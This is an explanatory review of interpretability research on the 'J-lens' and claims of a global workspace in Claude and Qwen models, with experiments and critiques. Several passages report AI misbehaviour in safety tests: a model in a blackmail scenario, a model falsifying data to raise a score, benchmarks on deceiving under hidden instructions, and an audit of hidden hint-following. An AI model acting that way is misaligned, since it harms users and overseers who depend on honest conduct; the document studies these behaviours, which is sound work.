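The J-lens can only name concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" shows up as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" only as "black". What researchers can find therefore depends partly on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda and his colleagues Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found that a single token meaning "what does it mean" often appeared in J-lens readings of ambiguous sentences. A model with an English vocabulary could have a similar representation, but the J-lens would have no single token for it.

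Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around this limit. The template lens covers a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that stop just before w would naturally appear, and the researchers average the activations at the last position to get μ_w. The word's vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of activations over all the passages, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. This is the direction that best separates passages leading to w from other passages, under standard assumptions. By Stein's lemma, it would also approximate a J-lens vector if the activations were normally distributed.

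On 126 prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single tokens and much worse on longer words, while the template lens did about equally well on all lengths. On a prompt that involved photosynthesis, the J-lens found only "phot", while the template lens found the whole word. Like the tuned lens, the template lens relies on correlations, and it sometimes gives the final answer too early. At the final layer, its top 10 included the model's next word only 67% of the time. It also needs several hundred forward passes per word. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B and J-lenses for eight models.

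The oracle lens uses two trained models instead of a word list. The researchers first trained one to turn any phrase into a template vector, then trained the other, the oracle, to suggest phrases whose vectors could rebuild a given activation as a sparse non-negative sum. While Claude Haiku 4.5 read an email in a blackmail test, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" at an ordinary word in the sign-off. At most positions, its phrases resembled likely continuations of the text, but at full stops and line breaks they were often comments on the situation.

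The oracle is a language model, so it can suggest plausible phrases that the activation doesn't contain. To limit this, the researchers kept the first model fixed while they trained the oracle, so that training could not produce a private code between the two. On new texts, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This figure isn't comparable with the J-space's 10%, because for the 31% the researchers first rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction and did not subtract a random control.

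## What happens when the J-space is changed or removed?

A word that ranks high in the J-lens could still be a by-product of a computation elsewhere in the activation. To test whether the model uses the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues swapped its contents, removed them, and disabled the attention heads that seem to carry them between token positions. Most of the interventions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* were done on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

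### Swapping an unspoken step

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the J-lens at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors at every token position and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's top answer became "6".

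A swap can also change words other than the one swapped in. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The model produced "morning" before the rhyme, so the "light" vector did more than push the model to say "light".

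A larger test used 50 factual questions with one unspoken step and random replacement concepts from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the correct answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction. The success rate was 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because it could make the original answer less likely but would rarely make the new one the top prediction. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded much less often in all three models.

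Another possibility is that the "ant" vector works because it overlaps with the vector for "6". If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". But swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%. Nanda considers a related explanation, in which "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, so both swaps change the same general Frenchness. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely in Claude, although swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate in his own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B.

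To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model gets 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing the vector for 42 with the vector for 63 in the J-space changed the model's top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The vector for 63 can't simply contain the answer, because the answer depended on which step it replaced. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

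### One swap for many questions

If the J-space is a workspace, different computations should be able to use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about different properties of the same country, such as France's capital, language and continent. They made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each prompt, and the model answered correctly for China every time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, argues that all the answers come from one shared representation, because the swap could have changed at most one answer if each question had its own copy. This holds only if the copies point in different directions. The swap covered every token position across a band of layers, so it would also have changed several copies that shared a direction. The result is good evidence that different computations use a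 common format, but not that they read from a single copy.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 (40%) made the correct answer for the new concept the model's top prediction. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). At normal strength, success varied by category, from 42 of 48 for countries to 0 of 48 for number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, and animal swaps rarely worked. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept.

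Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present in the J-space before the swap, measured as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model might compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for "three" or "four". Nanda warns that errors in the lens vectors matter more for interventions than for readouts, because an inaccurate vector removes only part of a concept and adds an error. The 0 of 48 result is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles numbers, especially since swaps of 21 and 42 worked in the arithmetic example.

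### Does the rest of the activation do the same job?

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions that represent the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors without the J-lens, split each one into a J-space component and a remainder, and used each part separately for swaps.

In the first task, the model silently chose an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then named it. The concept vectors came from the "Tell me about" requests described in the last section, and each J-space component combined up to 16 J-lens vectors. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five predictions. The second task used 90 two-step questions. To make the vector for each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then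 subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. Each J-space component combined 25 J-lens vectors, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer was the model's top prediction.

| Task | Variance in the J-space component | Success with J-lens vectors | With the J-space component | With the rest | With the rest, J-space clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the chosen item | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
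| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In both tasks, the smaller part of the vector had the larger effect. But in the naming task, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. The variance here is a share of squared length, so a component with 6.5% of the variance has √0.065, or about 25%, of the whole vector's length. Rescaling it to match the whole vector makes it about 3.9 times as long, while the rest, which already has 97% of the length, grows by only 3%. The test therefore compares the two parts' effects at equal length, not at their natural sizes, where the rest is about 3.8 times as long as the smaller part.

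Another experiment partly answers this concern. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any thought it detected. When they added the "lightning" vector while the model read the user's message, the model reported lightning. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector wasn't making it say "lightning" unconditionally. They then tested the J-space component and the remainder of each concept vector at a range of strengths. At its best strength, the J-space component produced reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength, so its greater natural length probably wouldn't make up for its weaker effect.

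On the two-step questions, the J-space component succeeded more than twice as often as the rest. The study doesn't mention any rescaling for these questions. If the parts kept their natural sizes, the J-space component did this while only 33–42% as long as the rest, which would be better evidence about what the two parts normally contribute.

The last column of the table shows the results of testing whether the rest works through the J-space. Later layers might detect the concept from the rest and write it into the J-space, so the researchers clamped the relevant J-space coordinates to their values from the unmodified run. The drop to zero in the naming task is less informative than it seems, because the concept is also the answer. In the last layers, a token's J-lens vector is nearly the same as the row of the unembedding matrix that sets its logit, so clamping that coordinate at every layer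 prevents the logit from rising, even if the rest affects the answer without going through the J-space. For the two-step questions, the researchers clamped the coordinates of the intermediate concept instead of those of the answer, so the fall from 28% to 6% is clearer evidence that the rest acts mainly through the J-space.

### Tasks that a swap leaves unchanged

According to global workspace theory, routine processing can go on without the workspace. A good test is to find tasks that need the same information, and see whether a swap affects only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in an unnamed language, followed by different tasks, and swapped the language's J-lens vector for another at the tokens of the question. The results for one Spanish passage were:

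| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first three followed the swap on almost every trial, but the swap had little effect on the other two tasks. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every kind of task. A concept can therefore be present in the J-space without affecting the task, so a J-lens readout is not necessarily a record of the model's reasoning.

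However, the swap changed the activations at the question's tokens but not at the passage's tokens. As the model continued the passage, its attention heads could still read Spanish words and grammar from it. The experiment shows that the model can continue a passage without the correct language in the J-space at the question's tokens, but not that it could do so without the J-space altogether.

A second experiment made the swap at every position, using 11 passages with lines of similar length. The model had to continue the passage with suitable line breaks, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. In one example, numbers never appeared in the J-lens while the model was continuing the text. They appeared at 20 positions when it had to state the count, and at more when it had to give the first letter. Swapping every number in the forties for one in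 the sixties changed the stated count from "46" to "65" and the letter from "F" to "S", but did not move the line break.

Swapping the amounts of two vectors that are both nearly absent changes almost nothing, so the unchanged line break adds little to what the readout had already shown. The more interesting result is that the same information enters the J-space when a question requires it. The evidence would be stronger if a change outside the J-space moved the line break without affecting the stated count, because that would complete a double dissociation.

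### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The J-space also seems to function differently at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that imply a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a country that the sentence does not describe, and then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept.

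Removing it in late layers (75–92) made the model less likely to say "France" in either case. Removing it in early workspace layers (38–54) hardly affected naming but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. An equally large change involving another concept from the same category increased these failures much less. Dehaene and Naccache compare the early J-space to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates suppress a response that comes readily to mind.

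This result is especially useful because it doesn't follow from how the J-lens works. The "France" vector is, by definition, a direction that makes the model more likely to say "France". Yet removing it also made the model more likely to say "France", so the model must have been using the vector for something else, apparently to represent what it should avoid.

### Removing the strongest vectors everywhere

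Swaps and single-vector ablations test one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues projected out the 10 most active J-lens vectors at each token position, across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for any token among the unmodified model's 10 most likely outputs, so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions differ only in which layers they cover. A typical activation contains about 25 active J-lens vectors, so many remain, and Anthropic exaggerates when it describes the ablation as deleting the J-space entirely.

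The strength of the evidence depends on the control, which differed from one measurement to another:

| Measurement after the ablation | Control |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions and ordinary text prediction | Random directions, at the medium layer range only |
| Fourteen standard and custom tasks | None reported |
| Language about experience | Several other changes of equal size |
| Honesty after reflection training | The same ablation in the model before that training |

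On the two-step questions, the unmodified model was almost always right, and heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. On ordinary text, the ablation changed most predictions much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had to infer from context. In one passage, it had to infer the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. With the strongest vectors removed, the model still wrote a plausible continuation, but it didn't use this inference.

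Random directions are a weak control here because they usually capture much less of an activation than directions chosen for their strength. Unless the researchers rescaled the random edits, the comparison partly reflects the size of the edits. A fairer control would pick the 10 strongest vectors from a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors.

### Fourteen tasks

Even heavy ablation had little or no effect on multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether sentences are grammatical. But the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on trivia questions, analogies, two-step questions, summarising, translation, writing sonnets, and decoding a Caesar cipher.

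These tasks had no random or equal-size control, so the apparent division between simple and flexible processing could reflect general damage to the model. Such damage would also be easier to detect in some tasks than in others. Several tasks in the first group offer a few options or contain the answer in the text, so a damaged model might still answer correctly, which is less likely when it has to answer a trivia question or write a sonnet. Comparing Sonnet with Haiku shows how large the drop is, but not whether an equally large change elsewhere in the activation would have caused it.

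The remaining two tasks provide some evidence that the intervention did not damage the model generally. Both used the same school mathematics problems, but in one the model wrote out its reasoning and in the other it answered directly. Performance fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, even though this required far more text, in which errors could build up. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

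The ablation may also remove plans for later words. The J-lens picks out words the model might output at any later point, while the exemption protects only likely outputs at the current position. In a sonnet, the ablation could delete a rhyme planned for the end of the line. Some of the drop in performance on writing tasks may come from losing planned words rather than an understanding of the context.

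Dehaene and Naccache describe preliminary results from a test that compares more similar tasks. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. For example, if "violin" comes first, "river" always comes last. Ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. Both versions require the same association, though the longer one may simply be harder.

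### Language about experience

The ablation with the most thorough controls tested how models describe experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness, and removed the 10 strongest J-lens vectors in layers 38–54. All three models still wrote fluently, but their language became more detached and mechanical. Another language model scored the responses for experiential language, and the scores fell sharply.

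Control changes of the same size left the scores close to normal. These used directions from the model's activations on unrelated text and from SAE decoders, among others. The size of the change is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. The scores also fell when the models described someone else's experience, such as a person's wait for dreaded news, so the effect is not specific to how a model describes itself.

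The ablation may still have worked partly by making certain words less likely. Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the top 10 J-lens tokens at 58% of position and layer combinations, and "feeling" at 17%. Removing those vectors makes the model less likely to use the words later, whether or not the vectors also represent an internal state. Stories written under the same ablation were only slightly worse, but they too contained less experiential language.

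### Testing the effect of reflection training

The reflection training taught Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when asked to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues then tested the model without asking it to reflect and removed J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection that had become more active after training. They removed 176 vectors for the first benchmark and 63 for the second. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more dishonest behaviour.

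| Benchmark | Before training | Before training, with ablation | After training | After training, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Resisting hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, the ablation removed most of the improvement from training but had no effect on the original model. On the second, it raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10. Some of the lost improvement on the second benchmark may therefore come from an effect the ablation has even without training.

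### Do MLP blocks read the J-space more strongly?

A transformer could broadcast the contents of a workspace to later layers at the same position and, through attention, to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for both kinds of broadcast in the model's weights.

MLP gain measures how strongly a later layer responds to a direction. It is calculated by passing a direction of length 1 through the next MLP block on its own and dividing the length of the output by the median for random directions. A gain of 1 therefore means that the block responds about as strongly as it does to a typical random direction. The gain for J-lens vectors was near 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them, and then fell. The gain for directions written by the previous layer's neurons stayed near 1 throughout.

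They also sorted SAE decoder directions into six groups by kurtosis, which measures how sharply a direction singles out particular J-lens tokens. The top 1% had the highest gain, while the bottom half stayed near the level of random directions. Comparing these groups is better than comparing with random directions alone, because all six came from the same SAE. In the early workspace layers, the top group even had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that the J-lens captures only part of the model's workspace.

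Individual neurons showed a similar pattern. For each neuron, the researchers found which of 12,000 SAE directions, 2,000 from each of the six groups, best matched its input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. The top group's share reached 42% in some layers, compared with 6% for the bottom group. Anthropic reports that, in some parts of the network, about 100 times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

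These results are partly expected. A J-lens vector is a direction with a strong average effect on the final output, and a direction that later MLP blocks amplify is likely to have such an effect. Sorting SAE directions by kurtosis doesn't fully solve this problem, because the kurtosis is calculated with the J-lens. Directions with equally strong effects on the output, but no link to particular words, would be a better control. The gain measurement is also approximate, since an MLP block normally receives a whole activation rather than a single direction.

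### The heads that carry it between positions

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another, using two measures. The first is gain, calculated as for the MLP blocks but from the head's value and output matrices. The second, label preservation, tests whether the head's output for a vector is closer to that vector than to any other J-lens vector. If the output for "France" is closest to the "France" vector, the head scores 1 for that vector, and if three other vectors are closer, it scores 1/4. They averaged these scores and subtracted the result for random directions, so that a head that copies everything equally well scores zero.

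They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both measures, took each head's worse rank, and called the best 1% the broadcast heads. They repeated the selection for five other sets of directions. The best-matched control in the study's analysis of the weights was one of these, a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. The heads selected for the J-lens vectors scored much higher on both measures than those selected in the same way for the rotated copy, so the vectors' lengths and angles can't explain the high scores.

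The researchers then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero and compared the effects with those of removing equally many random heads from the same layers:

| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the model's top next-token prediction changed | 5% | 2% |

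Removing the broadcast heads displaced 33% of the J-lens tokens, 2.4 times as many as removing random heads, and changed 2.5 times as many predictions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the broadcast heads change what the J-space contains, and influence the output only through it. These measurements don't show that very clearly, because the two effects are about equal relative to the control. The random heads matched the broadcast heads in number and layer but not in how strongly they affect the residual stream, so the broadcast heads might have a stronger effect overall.

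In the test with implanted thoughts, the researchers added a concept while the model was reading the user's message, so the model needed some way to carry it forward to its answer. Removing the broadcast heads reduced the rate at which the model reported the concept from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads slightly increased it. Removing the broadcast heads also reduced experiential language about a third as much as ablating the J-space did, while removing random heads had almost no effect.

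## Does the evidence justify the name "global workspace"?

The experiments in the last section suggest that Claude reasons with some of the representations it could put into words. Calling them a global workspace is a stronger claim, because global workspace theory also describes how information enters the workspace, how much fits and where it goes next. The requirements below come mainly from a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, add that the workspace's current contents influence what enters next. Anthropic invited both commentaries, and Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the theory because they helped develop its neuronal version.

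| Requirement | What it means in the brain |
|---|---|
| Global availability | Information in the workspace can serve speech, reasoning and the control of action |
| Limited capacity | People attending to one thing can miss another, even a person in a gorilla costume |
| Competition for entry | One item keeps others out, and current contents influence what enters next |
| Ignition | Above a threshold, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads, while below it activity quickly dies away |
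| Broadcast | Neurons with long-range connections send the same information to all the specialised processors |
| Self-monitoring | The system represents its own errors, its confidence and the limits of its knowledge |

### Global availability and broadcast

Global availability has the best support. A single J-space swap could change the answers to several questions about a country, and Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space meets this requirement. The support is incomplete because only 40% of such swaps succeeded at normal strength.

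Broadcast is harder to judge because the theory assumes a set of specialised processors that all receive the same message. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of self-contained processors outside the J-space. A transformer may instead have many overlapping circuits, and it is unclear how many of them a message must reach to count as global. Some attention heads do copy J-lens vectors between positions, but Butlin and colleagues point out that the heads' scores are averages, so a head with a high score might copy only part of the J-space.

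Butlin and colleagues also distinguish a set of widely usable representations from a single stream whose representations share mechanisms and influence one another. For example, representations useful for arithmetic and representations useful for creative writing might both be reportable but reach the rest of the model by separate routes. The J-lens would find both because both make certain words more likely, even if they had little else in common.

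### Capacity and competition

The theory predicts that new contents push out old ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category. Words from a category stayed among the top 25 J-lens tokens throughout their block, but most dropped out within a few words of the next block's start. Their disappearance seemed to depend more on the arrival of a new category than on the passage of time.

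A ranking produces some competition by itself, since only 25 tokens can be in the top 25. Relevance could also explain the result, because "whale" is less relevant once a list has moved from animals to colours, even if the model can represent both. Another experiment gives more direct evidence of a limit. The model could represent two concepts at the same token position, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while representing another concept. Dehaene and Naccache call this interference moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those in humans. The difficulty may also arise simply because following two instructions at once is harder.

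The J-lens is a poor way to count concepts. Butlin and colleagues note that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have separate vectors, so one concept could count three times, while a concept without its own token might not count at all. Any limit on the number of concepts also applies to only one token position at a time. Attention heads can retrieve what the model computed at earlier positions, whereas human working memory fades within seconds.

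### Control over what enters

To test whether a model can deliberately bring a thought to mind, as people can, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens token across a range of layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". Concepts the model was told to ignore appeared less often than those it was told to focus on, but more often than those that weren't mentioned, similar to how people have trouble not thinking of a white bear when they try not to.

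Priming could explain much of this, because merely mentioning a concept sometimes had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it. Priming is less likely to explain "seven", which the model had to calculate.

The task also affected what entered the J-space. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model predicted one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked the model which part of speech would come next, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three positions in the same passage. The wording of the question may account for some of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what mechanism determines which representations enter the J-space.

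### The ignition experiment

The experiment with blended word embeddings, which helped locate the start of the workspace layers, also tested for ignition. Gurnee and colleagues blended 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about layer 38 it switched abruptly from one country to the other.

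The J-space showed a similar pattern. After the first few layers, the countries appeared in the J-lens only when the input was unambiguous. By layer 38, one country appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures. Across different sentences, the responses to these mixtures fell into two groups, one for each country, and the separation was clearest in the J-space.

In their first draft, written before these results existed, Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a model images of varying contrast to see whether J-space representations switch on at a threshold. They now describe the blending results as an all-or-none transition, but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

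Blending two countries differs from varying an image's contrast, because a faint image may not reach awareness at all, whereas a blend always points towards some country. The experiment shows which of two contents prevails in the model, but not whether a weak one stays out of the workspace. A steep threshold function could produce the same switch without any self-amplifying activity. In people, the same stimulus can also have different outcomes on different trials, while here the two outcomes came from different sentences. The result fits ignition but doesn't establish it. Ignition is also disputed in humans, where Ferrante and colleagues found mixed results.

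### No loops within a forward pass

In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought active. A transformer's layers run once for each token, in a fixed order, so a late layer can't send information back to an earlier one. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference. They add that a model has no spontaneous activity like that of a resting brain.

A deep network can imitate a loop that repeats a limited number of times, because a recurrent network that repeats a step ten times computes the same function as ten layers with identical weights. In the arithmetic example, 21, 42 and 49 appeared at successively later layers, as intermediate results might on successive passes through a loop.

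Attention between token positions doesn't remove the limit. Later positions can use layer 60's output only from layer 61 onwards, so it never reaches their layer 10. To bring a late result back to the early layers, the model has to write it as a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than a residual stream with thousands of numbers can hold.

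How much this matters depends on why the brain needs loops. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the important property may be the number of processing steps, which a transformer's layers can provide. If the workspace must instead sustain a thought without writing it down, a standard transformer can do so only for as many steps as it has layers.

### Self-monitoring

Some J-lens readings look like comments on the model's own behaviour. When the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid, "damn" and words about failure appeared. When researchers started its answer with an option it didn't prefer, "BUT" appeared, although the model did not go on to argue for its preferred option.

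Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the J-space reflected no consistent point of view. Afterwards, it contained reactions that fit the Assistant character, such as empathy or safety concerns, while the model was still reading the user's message.

Dehaene and Naccache call such findings preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They would like to know whether the J-space tracks the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. That would be a stricter test, because "damn" is also a likely word in any text about someone who fails at a task. A signal that followed real errors and helped the model correct them would be stronger evidence.

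### Is there a separate channel?

The J-lens vectors usually span the whole residual stream, so some critics object that Gurnee and colleagues have found useful directions rather than a channel separate from other processing. On this view, the model might still perform a task after J-space ablation because the task's representations don't align with single tokens, or because the model has backup mechanisms. Nanda replies that the notable finding is the intermediate results, which belong to neither the input nor the output. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space shares its units with other processing, and cite recordings from monkeys that may show a similar overlapping code in the brain.

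The theory requires contents to have a distinct role but not their own dimensions, so the objection doesn't refute it. However, the case for the name then rests on differences between tasks, and the dissociations in the last section were incomplete. One reader of the study reported that swapping "Spanish" for "French" made a model continue the passage in French, which didn't happen in the published experiment. A single informal trial is weak evidence, but the test is worth repeating on open models.

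### Is it a buffer of future words?

The J-lens looks for directions that make words more likely later, so we should expect it to find words the model might soon output. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a version of this objection in his Intrinsic Perspective essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that the method builds in reportability and that several of the results follow from it. Broadcast, for example, may mean only that later layers tend to use information with a strong effect on the output.

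Some published J-lens readings look like a buffer of upcoming words. In one safety test, a model falsified data to improve a performance score. The word "realistic" appeared in the J-lens, and Anthropic interpreted it as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the data look plausible. A critic replied that the model may only have been predicting upcoming words, since "improved", which also appeared in the readings, was the next word it wrote.

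The interventions are hard to explain if the J-space is only a buffer, though. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6", and removing "France" in early workspace layers made the model worse at avoiding the word. The J-space probably holds both planned words and intermediate results.

Hoel's more fundamental objection is that if consciousness just is reportable information, and reports are also the evidence for consciousness, then the theory can never conflict with the evidence. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers consciousness from the J-space. It does less damage to the claim about function, because the swaps could have failed, and many did.

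The Intrinsic Perspective also treats the division into early, middle and late layers as a prediction that could fail, since researchers compute the J-lens separately at each layer. The essay cites an outside analysis of open models that found no sharp three-block structure. That analysis was apparently based on Anthropic's code but was not an exact replication. Nanda also found overlapping bands in Qwen, and Gurnee and colleagues say that the transition is more gradual in some models and that their boundary between workspace and output layers is somewhat post hoc. A workspace might not need sharp boundaries, but the blocks in Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence that language models in general have a workspace.

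### Would any text predictor have one?

Perhaps any network that has to chain steps efficiently would store intermediate results in a format that many circuits can read. An AI researcher who commented on Hoel's essay argues that efficiency explains all the results, so the workspace theory adds no predictions. The researcher thinks only sharp ignition would distinguish a workspace.

Nanda expected to find such representations for similar reasons. The residual stream has to carry intermediate results, and a consistent direction for each concept lets many circuits use that concept. Training on text seems to be enough to produce the J-space, because the J-space existed before the model was trained as an assistant.

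Dehaene and Naccache see this as support for their theory, since brains and language models may have arrived at the same solution to the same problem. The theory has also led to useful experiments. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test in which people must override an automatic response, which led to the experiment on avoiding the word "France". Thinking about efficiency alone would not have led to that test. Nanda agrees that the theory seems to have made useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into matches that researchers notice afterwards.

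### Does a word-based lens find only words?

The J-lens starts from tokens, so it would find words whether or not the model also has wordless thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest another reason why the J-space may consist of words, which is that a language model can act only by producing tokens. Butlin and colleagues call the workspace that a model might really have the "W-space". It could contain different representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, but the J-lens has no separate vectors for these.

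The J-lens also produces a list without showing how its items relate. The list may include "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, without showing that the spider has the legs. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readings. These could be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content that they failed to recognise.

The best reply comes from concept vectors made without the J-lens. The part of each vector outside the J-space had much less effect on what the model reported than the part inside it. But all those concepts had names, so the experiment can't rule out wordless ones. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models able to generate images might develop a visual component in their workspace. Testing this would require a lens based on images as well as words.

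### What the logit lens had already shown

Earlier researchers had already found some of the same representations with the logit lens. They used it to find the unstated step in a two-step question, and changed the model's answer by patching along the direction they found. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the workspace-like structure, though less reliably in earlier layers.

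This makes the J-lens less of a breakthrough, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for the representations. Agreement between the two lenses adds only modest support, because both use the unembedding matrix. Nanda finds it more convincing that, in the arithmetic example, concept vectors made by averaging activations, without either lens, worked in the same bands of layers as J-lens vectors.

### Tests on open models

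Most of the evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights are not public. Besides the experiments with mixed results described earlier, Nanda and his colleagues repeated two others on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping an item the model had silently chosen had a weak but positive effect on which item it named. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well.

They also tested whether the Chinese tokens they found in J-lens readings of ambiguous sentences affect the model's answers. Steering away from four such tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. For example, the steered model answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of health benefits. But ablating the tokens had little effect, and Nanda notes that steering might simply have damaged the model.

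Nanda's group needed only about an hour and four texts to build a J-lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses J-lenses on models with 40, 60 and 64 layers. It reads each lens two-thirds of the way through the model, a depth it fixed in advance based on Gurnee and colleagues' findings. The study applies the method to more models but doesn't test whether they have a workspace.

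An outside audit of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested whether the J-lens can detect reasoning that a model doesn't mention. The model answered multiple-choice questions about counting, digit sums and remainders, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The auditor removed the cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, then tried to tell from the J-lens whether the model had followed the hint.

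The auditor turned the J-lens reading at layer 20 into a score, using a list of words selected on two versions of the hint. On 282 examples with three other versions of the hint, this score did no better than a method that counted words in the transcript. The auditor concluded that the J-lens is good for generating hypotheses but not yet a useful detector. The test covered one small model and one behaviour. It is also weak evidence about whether a workspace exists, because a model could have one that the J-lens reads poorly.

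### A rival way to read activations

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. It can express phrases and relationships that the J-lens can't, but it takes more compute to train, and its descriptions may include plausible but unfounded details. Viswanath used one to test what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could report. Following Gurnee and colleagues, Viswanath split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, and injected each part into the model's activations.

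When the injection contained only the remainder, the model never named the concept, while the autoencoder named it about 100% of the time. Viswanath also combined the J-space component of one concept with the remainder of another. The model named only the concept from the J-space component, but the autoencoder identified both. The autoencoder gave no false positives in four controls: no injection, a random direction inside the J-space, a random direction outside it, and a wrong label.

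The remainder did affect the model, raising the log-probability of the concept's token by 21 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 1.3 billion. The token could still be unlikely after this increase, since an initial probability of one in a trillion would rise to only about 0.1%.

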